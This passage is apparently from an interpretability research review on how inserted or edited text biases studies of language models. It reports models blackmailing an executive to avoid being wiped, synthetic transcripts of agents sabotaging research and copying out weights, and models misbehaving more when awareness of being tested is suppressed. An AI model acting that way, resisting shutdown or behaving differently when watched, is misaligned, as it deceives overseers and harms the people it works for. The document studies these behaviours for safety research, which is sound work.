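Experimenters can also make the inserted text sound more like the model's own writing. Wang and colleagues gave the writer of the insertions five examples of the model's normal answers to imitate. Opus 4.5's detection rate then fell from 34% to 6% for reasoning, from 35% to zero for answer openings, and from 9% to zero for earlier turns. Resistance fell too, but by less. Google's Gemma 3 27B almost never flagged ordinary insertions, but it flagged 96% of those rewritten in a cutesy internet dialect and only 1% of those rewritten in capital letters with exclamation marks.

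When researchers let Opus 4.5 explain its verdicts, it usually cited voice or phrasing for inserted answers. For inserted reasoning, it cited unusual structure in 97% of explanations, mainly the visible tag that marked the start of a reasoning block. The researchers had to put this block in the visible answer because outsiders cannot write in Opus 4.5's real hidden reasoning. The tag may have revealed the insertion, but the untampered answers printed as examples contain the same tag. The model's explanations also may not give the actual reasons for its verdicts.

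### Misleading clues in longer transcripts

Researchers often replay much longer transcripts than these and study misconduct rather than taste. Wang and colleagues gave models 500 synthetic transcripts in which an AI agent sabotages research, copies out model weights or reads data without permission. They cut each transcript shortly before one of the later misaligned actions, let the model produce the next step, and then asked who wrote the earlier turns. Opus 4.5 answered "not me" for 88% of the transcripts.

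This number has no control, because the researchers had no practical way to get transcripts of serious misconduct that Opus 4.5 had produced itself. Without that comparison, a model that denied every bad action would score as high as one that correctly identified its own writing. This is a realistic concern because Claude Opus 4.6 answered "not me" to nearly all the coding transcripts in another test, including most of its own successful ones.

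That test used ordinary coding tasks and chats, for which the researchers could collect each model's own transcripts. Under the standard wording of the question, Opus 4.5 had a balanced accuracy of 80% on coding and 52% on chats, while GPT-5.2 had 41% and 74%. If models had a general ability to recognise their own work, one would expect more consistent scores across kinds of transcript.

Gemini and GPT-5.2 were more likely to claim a coding run as their own if it had solved the problem, whichever model had produced it. Gemini 2.5 Pro, given a successful run by Claude Sonnet 4.5, claimed to remember the whole thought process. A model with this bias will appear to recognize its own runs whenever they happen to be the better ones.

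Another clue came from the testing software. When researchers saved conversations by GPT-5.2 and reloaded them, the software added a hidden tag containing a message identifier to the end of each assistant turn. The tags reached the model but did not appear in the transcript viewer, so researchers can find them only by inspecting the raw request. Opus 4.5 cited these tags as evidence that it had not written the text. Leaving them in changed its attribution rate on chats by 24 percentage points, and on coding transcripts by about 8 points in the opposite direction. An activation study that reloads saved transcripts could have the same problem, since the tag's tokens would affect every activation after them.

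Wang and colleagues also compared models on the same 198 existing conversations, replacing one assistant turn in each with text from another source. They asked each model how likely it was that someone had inserted the turn. Opus 4.6 did best, with an AUROC of 0.80, and three older GPT models scored below 0.5. The tested models had not written the original turns either, so the test measures sensitivity to a break in the conversation more than self-recognition.

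When the researchers only asked models to continue these conversations, all 14 models mentioned tampering in fewer than 1% of their replies. In one case, a passage about a software tool interrupted a conversation about Holocaust denial. Claude Sonnet 4 put the chance of tampering at 100% when asked, but when told to continue, it returned to the original subject without mentioning the interruption. A model's failure to mention tampering is therefore weak evidence that it has treated a transcript as its own.

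### An inserted word and an injected concept

All of these experiments measure behaviour, so they do not identify how models detect inserted text. A model could reread the conversation and check whether the text resembles its usual output, or it could use what remains of its earlier plans. The inserted-word experiment in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* was designed to distinguish these two possibilities. Opus 4.1 denied meaning to say a prefilled word unless researchers had first injected the matching concept.

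The model had to read a sentence such as "The painting hung crookedly on the wall" and say which word came to mind. The researchers supplied an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its answer. To make the vector for a word, they recorded activations just before the model responded to a request to talk about that word, then subtracted the average activations for 100 other words. They added this vector at the tokens of the sentence, before the inserted answer, and repeated the experiment with 50 pairs of sentences and words.

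To control for a general disturbance that might make the model more agreeable, the researchers measured the fall in disavowals against trials with no injection or with an unrelated concept, using whichever had fewer disavowals. The effect did not appear when they injected the concept into the later question instead, so the concept had to be present before the word. They also measured whether the model could still copy out the sentence, in case the injection had wiped out the text.

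The result suggests that Opus 4.1 partly judges whether it meant a word by checking the word against earlier activations. G. and Lindsey found that swapping keys and values changed a model's report about a prefill, which also suggests this. But the effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1 and weaker in other Claude models, and the researchers used only one wording of the question. They also note that models never encounter injected vectors in training.

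### What the content-agnostic objection reaches

In a better-known experiment from the same work, the researchers told a model that they could inject "thoughts" into its activations, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. At the best settings, Opus 4.1 both noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. This might suggest the model can recognise the content of its own internal state.

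Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, dispute that part. They repeated the experiment on two large open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, with 821 concepts. Both models could report that something had happened, and neither reported an injection in control trials. The models were much worse at naming the injected concept. At the best layer for each task, Qwen detected 54% of injections but named only 14% correctly. Of its wrong guesses, 75% were "apple", whatever the concept was.

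Lederman and Mahowald also stopped the injection just before Qwen began to answer. Qwen still detected injections about as often as before, but at middle and later layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. They conclude that a model detects an anomaly without knowing its content, and that correct names come mostly from the injection pushing the model towards the word as it writes. Even the detection result needs some caution, because at one setting the injection also led Qwen to claim in 29% of coherent answers that it felt as though it had hands, although it reported injected thoughts more often than that.

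The objection applies to the claim that models can identify an injected concept. It mostly doesn't apply to the inserted-word result, because that experiment never requires the model to name a concept, and the effect depends on the concept matching the word. If the model detected only that something was odd, a matching concept would have no more effect than any other. In Opus 4.1, the inserted-word effect peaked slightly over halfway through the layers, while detection of injected thoughts peaked about two-thirds of the way through, so the two abilities probably use different mechanisms.

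Lederman and Mahowald tried one variation that resembles a prefill. They replaced the model's "Ok" in an earlier turn with a concept word, such as "Bread". Neither model then claimed to detect an injected thought when there was no injection, so an out-of-place word in the model's own turn was evidently not enough to produce that claim. The researchers did not ask whether the model had meant to say the word.

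A model can disown a text for other reasons too. In *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?*, Nguyen, Ahmed and Kim (2026) asked ten open models the same question about intention after inserted text had led them to give harmful answers. None reliably recognised such answers, and on average the models said they had intended about a quarter of them. Asking about tampering instead changed the results. Much of the ability to disown the answers seemed to depend on the models' representation of refusal, so a model may disown a harmful answer because it would normally refuse to give one, even if it has no memory of planning something else. This could also explain why Opus 4.5 disowned 88% of misaligned transcripts.

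### When the reaction becomes part of the recording

The main difficulty for activation studies is that activations recorded after forced text may include the model's reaction to the forcing. None of these experiments measured the size of that reaction in the activations. A model might detect a mismatch while reading the text, or only when asked who wrote it, and a probe on the forced words would be affected only in the first case.

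Resistance raises a more immediate problem because it happens while the model is still answering. In the continuations where Opus 4.5 resisted, 63% contained a phrase such as "actually" or "on reflection" before the model changed course. Suppose a researcher wants activations that represent a preference for blockbusters, forces an opening that favours them, and averages the activations over the rest of the answer. Some of those activations will come from text in which the model is returning to a preference for indie games. Reading the answers would catch many of these cases, but in 40% of the resisted continuations the model drifted back without acknowledging the inserted position.

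If the answers favouring indie games are free and those favouring blockbusters are forced, any reaction to forcing will occur only in the blockbuster group. Forcing both groups removes part of this difference, but only the blockbuster text conflicts with the model's preference. Writing the insertions in the model's own style also helps only partly. In Opus 4.5, it nearly eliminated detection but reduced resistance by less.

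Activations recorded at the last token before the insertion cannot reflect the model's reaction to the inserted text, but they come from a point when the model was still on track to produce its usual answer.

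## Edited reasoning compared with resampled reasoning

Researchers also insert text into a model's reasoning to find out what causes its answer. This reasoning, the chain of thought a model writes before answering, can run to hundreds of sentences, most of which may make no difference. Correlation is a poor guide to which ones matter. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) had a small model decide whether to interview job applicants. Reasoning that contained "Therefore, the answer is no" was followed by a no 99% of the time, but the sentence had almost no effect because the earlier reasoning had already determined the decision.

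Researchers can test whether a model's reasoning affects its answer by editing the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes. For example, a researcher might insert "But is that ethical?" into the reasoning of a model that is planning blackmail. If the model goes ahead anyway, ethical doubts may have no influence on it, or it may have ignored the sentence because it didn't fit what came before. In the second case, an objection that followed from the model's own reasoning might still have stopped it. Macar and colleagues tried to tell these cases apart by resampling, which means keeping the reasoning up to a chosen point and having the model write the rest again many times.

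### Measuring what a sentence contributes

*Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation* (2024) had already used resampling to follow how the distribution of final outcomes changes from token to token, and *Thought Anchors* (2025) applied it to sentences. Macar and colleagues took the method to a scenario in which the model plays Alex, an assistant that handles a company's email. The emails reveal that Kyle, the new technology chief, is about to wipe Alex, and that he is having an affair. For each of four reasoning models, the researchers collected 20 chains of thought that ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations for each sentence. Another model sorted the resulting actions into six categories, ranging from explicit blackmail to acceptance. (The sampling settings favoured likely tokens somewhat, so this was not quite free generation, but the model chose every resampled word.)

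The importance of a sentence is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the outcomes with and without it:

$$\text{importance}=\sum_a p_{\text{without}}(a)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{without}}(a)}{p_{\text{with}}(a)}$$

Here $a$ runs over the possible outcomes. Suppose there are only two outcomes, and 80% of continuations end in blackmail when the sentence stays but 50% when a different sentence replaces it. The importance is 0.5 log(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 log(0.5/0.2), or 0.22 nats. If the rate fell only to 78%, the importance would be about 0.001 nats.

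The replacement has to differ in meaning from the original, or the original content is still in the reasoning. *Thought Anchors* found that when a model rewrites a calculation step, it usually produces another calculation step, whereas plans and recalled facts vary more. Macar and colleagues therefore use a separate language model to measure how similar each replacement is to the original, and count only those with below-median similarity.

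Even then, the idea may come back later. To measure this, the researchers search the new text for the closest match to the deleted sentence. If the match is close enough, they resample again from there. Resilience is the number of resamplings after which the idea returns. For example, if a sentence about using the affair as leverage returns after the first and second resamplings but not the third, its resilience is 2.

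Statements about self-preservation, such as "My primary goal is survival", had the lowest resilience in all four models, at roughly one to four rounds. All kinds of sentence looked about equally important until the researchers recomputed importance using only continuations from which the sentence's idea had disappeared completely. Self-preservation statements then scored about 0.001 to 0.003, and plans for action scored higher.

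The result for plans is weaker than it looks, because the corrected measure selects continuations by what the model wrote later. A model that blackmails Kyle will nearly always have written down a plan to do it, so continuations without a plan will mostly lack blackmail, even if the planning sentence had no effect. This selection explains the low score for self-preservation less easily, but that score covers only this one scenario.

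### Inserting sentences from four sources

With these measures, Macar and colleagues chose the five most important positions in each chain of thought and inserted sentences that might deter the model. The sentences expressed doubt, raised ethical concerns, suggested alternatives, asked about consequences, questioned the approach or called for a pause. They came from four sources:

- The researchers wrote some by hand.
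- They took some from other models' reasoning.
- They took some from the same model's reasoning in other runs, where the context was different.
- They resampled the rest, by having the model write a batch of candidates at the insertion point and keeping those with the intended meaning.

Sentences from the first three sources mostly had near-zero effects on the rate of blackmail and, in a second scenario, the rate of whistleblowing. Resampled sentences had larger effects, up to a 100% reduction for some targets. The pattern was similar at randomly chosen positions.

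The researchers also compared the 128 characters before the insertion with the 128 after it to see how the model immediately responded. The model could ignore the inserted sentence, acknowledge it but keep its plan, or change its plan. They repeated this on mathematics problems.

| Source of the sentence | Blackmail: no effect | Blackmail: acknowledged | Blackmail: plan shift | Whistleblowing: no effect | Whistleblowing: plan shift | Maths: no effect | Maths: plan shift |
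|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten | 24.5% | 10.7% | 64.7% | 14.0% | 78.5% | 9.2% | 64.7% |
| Other models | 26.1% | 9.7% | 64.2% | 25.7% | 70.5% | 24.2% | 49.9% |
| Same model, other context | 27.6% | 10.3% | 62.0% | 17.8% | 77.8% | 22.5% | 48.6% |
| Resampled | 11.4% | 21.1% | 67.4% | 7.1% | 87.4% | 32.3% | 55.1% |

In the blackmail scenario, the model ignored resampled sentences less than half as often as the others. Most of the difference was in how often it acknowledged them, and it shifted its plan only three to five percentage points more often. The gap in final decisions was much larger. One reason may be that a plan shift can go in any direction. In one published example, the handwritten question "But wait, is this really the right approach?" led the model away from Kyle's passcode and towards exposing his affair. The researchers counted this as a plan shift, even though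 it brought the model closer to the behaviour they were trying to deter.

On mathematics the order reversed, and the model ignored 32.3% of resampled sentences but only 9.2% of handwritten ones. Resampled sentences still had the highest average score on a 0–5 scale of local effect (3.84 against 3.49 for handwritten ones), so the two local measures rank the two kinds of sentence differently. Macar and colleagues suggest that a mathematical correction depends less on context than a change of strategy does.

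### Whether the sentences were comparable

The gap in the blackmail result must come from differences between the sentences. Activations depend only on the tokens, and all four kinds of sentence follow the same earlier reasoning, so a resampled sentence carries no hidden intention. The result therefore doesn't show that a doubt the model "really has" works better than a doubt someone gives it.

Who wrote the sentences also can't explain the gap alone, because the same model wrote the sentences from other runs, and those had little effect either. They lacked a connection to the reasoning before them. In 2026 slides, Macar and colleagues explain the gap by error correction, in which the model treats an inserted sentence as "not me" or "not relevant" and ignores or overwrites it. The weak effect of the model's own sentences from other contexts fits "not relevant" better than "not me".

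But the sentences also differed in content. The researchers matched them by broad meaning, and the published examples show that the match was loose. One resampled sentence, "However, that's speculative", specifically doubted the preceding idea that Kyle's lover might have his passcode, while a handwritten counterpart, "Actually, I'm not sure about this", could refer to almost anything. A specific objection gives the model more reason to change course than a vague one, whoever wrote it. There could also be a selection effect. If the model never produced a suitable candidate at some positions, the resampled group would lack those positions, which may be where the model was hardest to deter.

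As a control, Macar and colleagues had an AI agent write the insertions with access to the model's token probabilities, so that it could choose likely wording. Its sentences still had less effect than resampled ones, so low probability is unlikely to explain the whole gap. But a vague sentence can be very probable, so the control doesn't separate the effect of how well a sentence fits from the effect of what it says.

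Handwritten text can have large effects when its content is specific. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had the open model gpt-oss-20b navigate a small grid by choosing one of four directions at each step. They interrupted its reasoning, added a sentence saying that its second-choice move was correct, and forced an immediate choice. The model switched to that move in every case where it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and in 62.5% of cases where the probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the choice in only 9.6% of cases.

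This sentence nearly states the answer, so it is a much stronger intervention than a general expression of doubt. The forced choice also gave the model no chance to write "wait" and correct itself. Text from outside can affect what a model does. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) studied a robot-control model that reasons before it acts, and found that replacing the reasoning with a version that named the wrong object lowered task success by 20.8 percentage points. Giving the model correct reasoning after a corrupted instruction recovered 47.8 points.

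A fairer comparison would have another model reword each resampled sentence, keeping its specific content and strength, and then insert both versions at the same point. If the reworded sentences worked as well as the resampled ones, differences in content would explain most of the original gap. Nobody appears to have run this test on decisions like the blackmail one.

### Moving reasoning to a prompt without the hint

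Macar and colleagues also used off-policy text deliberately. Models often follow a hint in a question, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)", without mentioning it in their reasoning. To find out how much of the hint's influence passes through the written reasoning, the researchers developed transplant resampling:

1. They asked a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions 100 times with a hint towards a wrong answer and 100 times without, and found 40 problems on which the hint raised the rate of that answer by more than 10 percentage points.
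2. For each problem, they picked a chain of thought that reached the hinted answer but never mentioned the hint.
3. They cut it off after the first sentence, placed that sentence after the same question without the hint, and generated 100 continuations.
4. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The hint is absent from the new prompt, so any rise in how often the model gives the hinted answer must come from the transplanted sentences. This rate usually climbed gradually over the chain of thought, with no single sentence responsible. The word "Wait" also appeared 30% less often when the model had seen a hint. Macar and colleagues conclude that the hint biases many small choices, such as which fact to recall and whether to reconsider. The last few points on each curve are less informative, because by then the reasoning has more or less stated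 the answer.

The transplanted text still strongly affects the answer. Okcu and colleagues also found this in their grid task when they combined the prompt from one decision with reasoning from another. The model assigned an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67 to the action that matched the reasoning, and 0.13 to 0.17 to the action that matched the prompt.

The reasoning can also come from a different model. *Unfaithful CoT transfers across model families, and resistance isn't reasoning*, an informal replication on a personal blog, gave the 14B model's reasoning to two smaller models. The share of hinted answers rose from 29% to 93% in a model from the same family and from 31% to 77% in Qwen3-1.7B, which is from a different family. Qwen3-1.7B mostly resisted when the reasoning contradicted the answer it already favoured, even when that reasoning was correct. The post also reports that the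 original set of 47 problems contained only 38 different questions, so the sample is smaller than it appears.

Long, coherent reasoning that leads to an answer has a strong effect even when it comes from elsewhere, but an isolated sentence that fits poorly may have very little. A researcher who edits one line and sees no change therefore can't conclude that longer reasoning has no effect.

### When the answer survives an edit

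von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*, tested edits on a much larger scale. They used nine open reasoning models and 1,157 problems in mathematics, science and logic, all of which every model could solve. At five points in each chain of thought, from 10% to 90% of the way through, they made one of seven changes. Some were harmless, like a correct next step from another model or a paraphrase of all the reasoning so far. Others added noise, either random characters or an unrelated passage from Wikipedia. The rest were misleading, such as a wrong step, a made-up mathematical fact or the start of reasoning about a different topic. The model then continued eight times, and the researchers counted it as robust if at least five answers were correct.

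Most models recovered almost every time, and the smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, did worst. After the Wikipedia passage, one model wrote that the passage was about slavery and the Civil War and that it should refocus on its two-digit number. Expressions of doubt, which normally made up about 15% of sentences, rose sharply after most edits and returned to normal within about five sentences. Recovery could also take much more text, and inserting the Wikipedia passage made the reasoning on mathematics problems at least 53% longer in all nine models.

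This supports the error-correction explanation, because an edit can cause an obvious reaction without changing the final answer. Recording only the answers would miss that reaction. But the experiment had no resampled sentences for comparison, so it cannot show that foreign text has less effect than the model's own. Its problems also have correct answers that the models were known to reach, so a model can check an inserted error against what it already knows how to solve. A model deciding whether to blackmail someone has no such check, so the robustness figures may not apply there.

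Paraphrasing fits this pattern less well. It kept the content but lowered accuracy more consistently than any other change, even deliberate errors. It also reduced doubt to about half its normal rate, and the models went on writing in the same confident style. In seven of the nine models, reasoning on mathematics problems became 22% to 62% shorter. So a model can adopt wording that isn't its own without expressing more doubt and still reason differently because of it. The comparison is imperfect because the paraphrase replaced everything up to that point, while the other changes affected only one step, and because an AI judge found that 2% to 8% of paraphrases were not equivalent to the original.

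Robustness seems to depend more on which model continues the reasoning than on which model wrote it. In another test, von Recum and colleagues swapped the model after an edit. The strongest model, QwQ-32B, was robust on 97% to 99% of problems whether it continued its own reasoning or a weaker model's, while the smallest reached only 65% to 68% whichever model's reasoning it continued. Forcing the single word "Wait" after an unrelated opening placed early in the reasoning also raised robustness on logic problems by an average of 20.5 percentage points.

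### What carries over to activations

Macar and colleagues measured text and decisions, not activations, but their results matter for activation studies that use edited reasoning. When a model ignores an inserted doubt, or drifts back from forced praise of blockbusters, its later activations do not represent the inserted idea. Resampling would give the researcher sentences that the model follows up on. It can be done before the activations are recorded. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) generates the reasoning first and records the activations from a replay.

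von Recum and colleagues did look at activations, using linear probes to distinguish edited reasoning from unedited reasoning at the end of the last step. Accuracy reached 99.6% for paraphrases. They take this as a sign that models represent their native reasoning differently, but a classifier that saw only the words might do as well, since the paraphrases have a recognisable style. The result shows that the difference is available in the activations, not that it would bias a probe for something else, such as doubt or deception.

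Resampling can also provide labels for activations. In *Predicting Future Behaviors in Reasoning Models Enables Better Steering*, Kortukov, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) generated ten new continuations after every sentence of responses that models had written themselves. They used these to estimate, at each point in the reasoning, the probability of a later behaviour, such as complying with a harmful request. Linear probes on the activations at the ends of sentences correctly predicted whether the behaviour was more likely than not in 64% to 91% of cases. Probes trained only on final answers, where the behaviour had already occurred, were much worse at predicting it from early reasoning. All the text was the model's own, so using freely generated text does not by itself ensure that a researcher is studying the activations that precede a decision.

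Ten continuations give only a rough estimate. In one example, the opening "Okay, so I need to" led to compliance 70% of the time, compared with 40% for "Alright, so I need to". If both openings had the same true rate, near 50%, a gap at least this large would still appear in about a quarter of such comparisons. *Forking Fast* (2026) addresses this problem. Noise can look like a decision point when there are few samples, but with many samples the outcome distribution becomes smooth except where the model actually changes course.

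When a sentence is too rare to get by resampling, a researcher might alter the activations so that the model writes it. In *VERS* (2026), a single small edit to the activations at a paragraph break raised the share of next paragraphs that opened with doubt from 8.8% to 35.1%, while a random vector of the same size gave 6.5%. The model still samples the wording, but from probabilities that the researchers have changed.

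No one has yet directly compared the two in terms of activations. Researchers could do this by inserting handwritten and resampled sentences at the same points, with the same specific content but different wording. They would record the activations on each sentence and on the text that follows, then check whether a probe trained on one kind works on the other.

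## How unusual inputs bias a probe

A probe trained on forced text can fail on freely written text for three reasons. First, it may have learned a shortcut, a feature that happens to separate the training examples but isn't the one the researcher wanted. Second, the probe's direction may mean something else on the new text. Third, the model may have behaved differently in the training examples because they looked like a test or a role-play, so they never contained the behaviour under study.

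### A shortcut in two dimensions

Suppose an activation has only two numbers. The first measures lying, and is 1 for a lie and −1 for a truth. The second measures surprise, and is 2 for text that has low probability under the model and −2 for high-probability text. A researcher writes false answers for the model, such as "Sydney" for the capital of Australia. These forced lies sit at (1, 2) because they have low probability. The researcher also writes the true answers, which sit at (−1, −2) because the model would have generated the same text.

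A mean-difference probe takes the average activation on lies, subtracts the average on truths, and uses the result as its direction. *The Geometry of Truth* (2023) proposes this method under the name mass-mean probing. Here the difference is (2, 4), which points along (1, 2), so the probe's score is

$$s=\text{lying}+2\times\text{surprise}$$

With a threshold of zero, the probe separates the forced examples perfectly, but it gets both of the other combinations wrong:

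| Text | Lying | Surprise | Score | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forced lie | 1 | 2 | 5 | Lie |
| Forced truth | −1 | −2 | −5 | Truth |
| Fluent free lie | 1 | −2 | −3 | Truth |
| Surprising truth | −1 | 2 | 3 | Lie |

The damage may not show up in the AUROC. If all the test text is fluent, lies score −3 and truths score −5. The AUROC is still 1, but the probe misses every lie because its threshold is zero. Moving the threshold to −4 would fix this, as long as all the text is equally fluent. If surprise instead follows a normal distribution with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 1, the AUROC falls to 0.76, because the score weights surprise twice as heavily as lying. If the test mixes fluent lies with surprising truths, the truths score higher than the lies.

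Collecting more forced examples of the same kind doesn't help, because a probe that measured only lying and a probe that measured only surprise would both separate the lies from the truths, leaving no reason to prefer either. The researcher also needs fluent lies and surprising truths. With equal numbers of all four kinds of text, the averages are (1, 0) for lies and (−1, 0) for truths, so the difference between them has no surprise component. *The Geometry of Truth* argues for the mean difference using a case like this, in which a second feature varies independently of truth. Surprise doesn't vary independently of truth when the researcher forces the false answers.

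### Shortcuts in real probes

Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, created this ambiguity in an experiment. A system prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and the model should report it truthfully to an ally but give a rival the opposite answer. With an ally, the true bit and the answer the task calls for are always the same, so a probe trained only on ally trials could be reading either. Jayabahu trained Gemma-2-9B with rewards until it answered falsely on every rival trial. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on ally trials had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials. A probe fitted on both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations, so the first probe's low score does not show that the model had hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

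A probe that tracked the called-for answer would score close to zero here, because that answer is the opposite of the truth on every rival trial. But two other models gave rivals the same answer whatever the bit was, and their ally-trained probes still ranked the truth fairly well, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. The mixed probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it may have read a copy of the bit stated in the prompt. All of these probes read the position just before the answer, so the problem can arise without any forced text.

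A probe can also learn to detect a prompt's format instead of the property it is meant to detect. Researchers often use probes to look for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. They usually train these probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chats, which differ in format. Devbunova (2026), in *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, rewrote real user requests in benchmark format, for example as multiple-choice questions. A standard probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct classed 94.5% of the rewritten requests as evaluations, but none of the ordinary ones. Devbunova had matched the training prompts for length, so length could not explain this result. Rewriting requests in a formal tone, without the benchmark layout, had almost no effect. When the training data contained both formats under both labels, the probe misclassified only 7.2% of the rewritten requests.

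*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) may overstate this improvement by describing it as recovering a genuine signal of context. All the conversational evaluation prompts came from one dataset, and the test prompts came from the same sources as the training prompts, so the new probe may have learned to recognise the sources. It also failed to class any of 920 prompts from the safety benchmarks AdvBench and HarmBench as evaluations.

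Probes for harmful requests have a similar weakness. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained probes that were over 98% accurate on held-out requests from the training datasets. They then made the harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". A probe on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct recognised only 20.6% of the altered AdvBench requests as harmless. When the researchers paraphrased these harmless requests to remove the original phrasing, accuracy rose to 96.0%. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) reports that deception probes trained only on neutral pairs also learn shortcuts, and that adding four writing styles to the training data helps them generalise to new styles.

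None of these studies measured surprise. They show that probes rely on shortcuts when the data contain them, but not how often surprise is the shortcut in forced data.

### When a direction changes its meaning

The worked example assumes that lying and surprise each keep their own direction in all text. If free lies changed a third number that stayed constant in the forced examples, the probe would give that number no weight and would miss those lies, however carefully the researcher had balanced surprise.

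An early paper, *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021), showed that what a neuron seems to represent can depend on the dataset. BERT is an older model that encodes sentences but does not write answers. The researchers chose single neurons (individual numbers in the activation) and read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated each neuron most. In Quora questions, neuron 221 seemed to respond to questions about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, its top sentences began with dates, and in novels they described people taking out objects such as a business card. The researchers found an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets. Randomly chosen directions also seemed to represent different things in different datasets.

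They trace much of this to the datasets occupying separate regions of activation space. The most extreme sentences in one region may have nothing in common with those in another. Some directions did keep their meaning across datasets. Within a single dataset, for about a quarter of the neuron-word pairs they checked, the word became steadily more or less common as the neuron's activation rose. Only 1.9% showed the same trend in all four datasets.

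Truth probes have the same difficulty. *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that the directions separating true from false answers differ from task to task, and that training on a larger mixture of tasks did not solve the problem. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) reports the criticism that a probe might find truth as judged from some perspective other than the model's own. The factuality directions that flipped in replayed conversations may be an example.

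If a direction has only moved, a researcher can retrain the probe on the new kind of text, but this won't work as well if the representation itself has weakened. Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, looked for such weakening in ten models. They altered true and false statements with typos, stray punctuation, unusual word order and translation, and retrained the probes on each altered set. On simple, unaltered statements, probes on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct had AUROCs of at least 0.96. The AUROCs of both linear and non-linear probes fell as the altered statements' perplexity rose, and so did the AUROC of asking the model directly whether each statement was true. On a harder benchmark, the decline was about as steep for questions the model normally answered correctly, so a lack of knowledge does not explain it.

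Translating statements into French or Spanish made the true and false ones harder to separate without measurably raising perplexity, so factors other than perplexity also mattered. Negating the statements changed neither perplexity nor the non-linear probe's AUROC. Earlier probes trained on ordinary statements had failed on negated ones, so those failures probably came from the trained probes rather than the model's representation.

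Haller and colleagues studied statements unlike a model's pretraining text. A sentence full of typos fits that description, but a well-written lie mostly doesn't. The lie is unusual because the model would rarely have written it in that conversation. The brittleness result is therefore only weak evidence that truth representations collapse on fluent forced text.

### When the input looks like a test

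A probe can also read activations correctly when the model is doing something other than what the researcher intended. Suppose a researcher writes a scenario in which a model could lie to avoid being shut down, and the model treats it as fiction. The researcher labels the model's false statements as lies, but the model wrote them as lines in a story. A probe trained on them may learn to detect storytelling rather than lying.

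Some evidence suggests that models distinguish tests from ordinary use. In *Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) found that probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct could separate the two kinds of prompt and also classed safety evaluations as tests. Format may account for part of this, as it did in Devbunova's experiment. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) derived a direction from 16 pairs of prompts that told the model it was talking either to a real user or to an AI evaluator. At the best layer, this direction separated real chats from benchmark questions with an AUROC above 0.7 in each of six models. The direction did not come from benchmark formatting, but the chats and benchmark questions still differed in format.

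Reading the model's answers does not reliably reveal this signal. In every model, at least 93.9% of answers showed no awareness of a test. The probe's scores correlated with whether an answer showed awareness about as weakly as scores from random directions did. A researcher who discards every transcript that mentions a test may therefore leave most of the internal signal in the data.

How much awareness changes behaviour is harder to establish. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (Feng, Minegishi and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work by Bloom that links mentions of testing to higher safety scores. That work is apparently Aranguri and Bloom's *Verbalized eval awareness inflates measured safety* (2026). The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes a similar pattern in Claude Sonnet 4.5. When researchers suppressed features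 for fake or suspicious content, the model mentioned testing less and misbehaved more.

Feng and colleagues tested one explanation for such results. They found neurons whose activations differed when a model wrote about being tested, and fixed 5,000 of them at their average values for other text. Before the change, 12.6% to 51.8% of answers mentioned testing, depending on the model and benchmark; afterward, at most 1.4% did. In the reasoning model QwQ-32B, refusals of harmful requests also fell, even among answers that had never mentioned a test. The loss of such mentions explained only 4–10% of the drop, while about half came from the part of the neurons' output that lies along the refusal direction. An intervention meant to suppress awareness of testing can thus reduce refusals directly, so a drop in refusals does not show how many of them the suspicion of a test had caused.

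The kind of test a model thinks it is taking also matters. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B complied with requests 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning described a test of its capabilities than when it described a test of its safety. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* attributes awareness to how plausible the task is rather than how realistic the scenario is. If so, adding realistic names and emails may not help much when the task is one that nobody would give a model.

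If a researcher collects lies in contrived scenarios and truths in ordinary chats, a probe can separate them by detecting the model's awareness that a scenario is contrived, rather than by detecting lies.

### When the model itself is unusual

Researchers sometimes train a model to lie or to hold false beliefs, because ordinary models seldom do so on demand. Such a model can write all of its own text, but its activations may be unusual whatever it reads or writes. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied 33 models with narrow extra training, for example on false facts about baking cakes. They ran each model and its original version on 10,000 samples of unrelated web text and averaged the difference between the two models' activations at each of the first five tokens.

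These averages showed what the training had been about. When the researchers added the difference for one of the baking models to its activations, the model included recipes in its answers to unrelated requests. An AI agent that could see such results and ask five questions identified the general aim of the training for 91% of the models, compared with 39% for an agent that had 50 questions but could not see the results.

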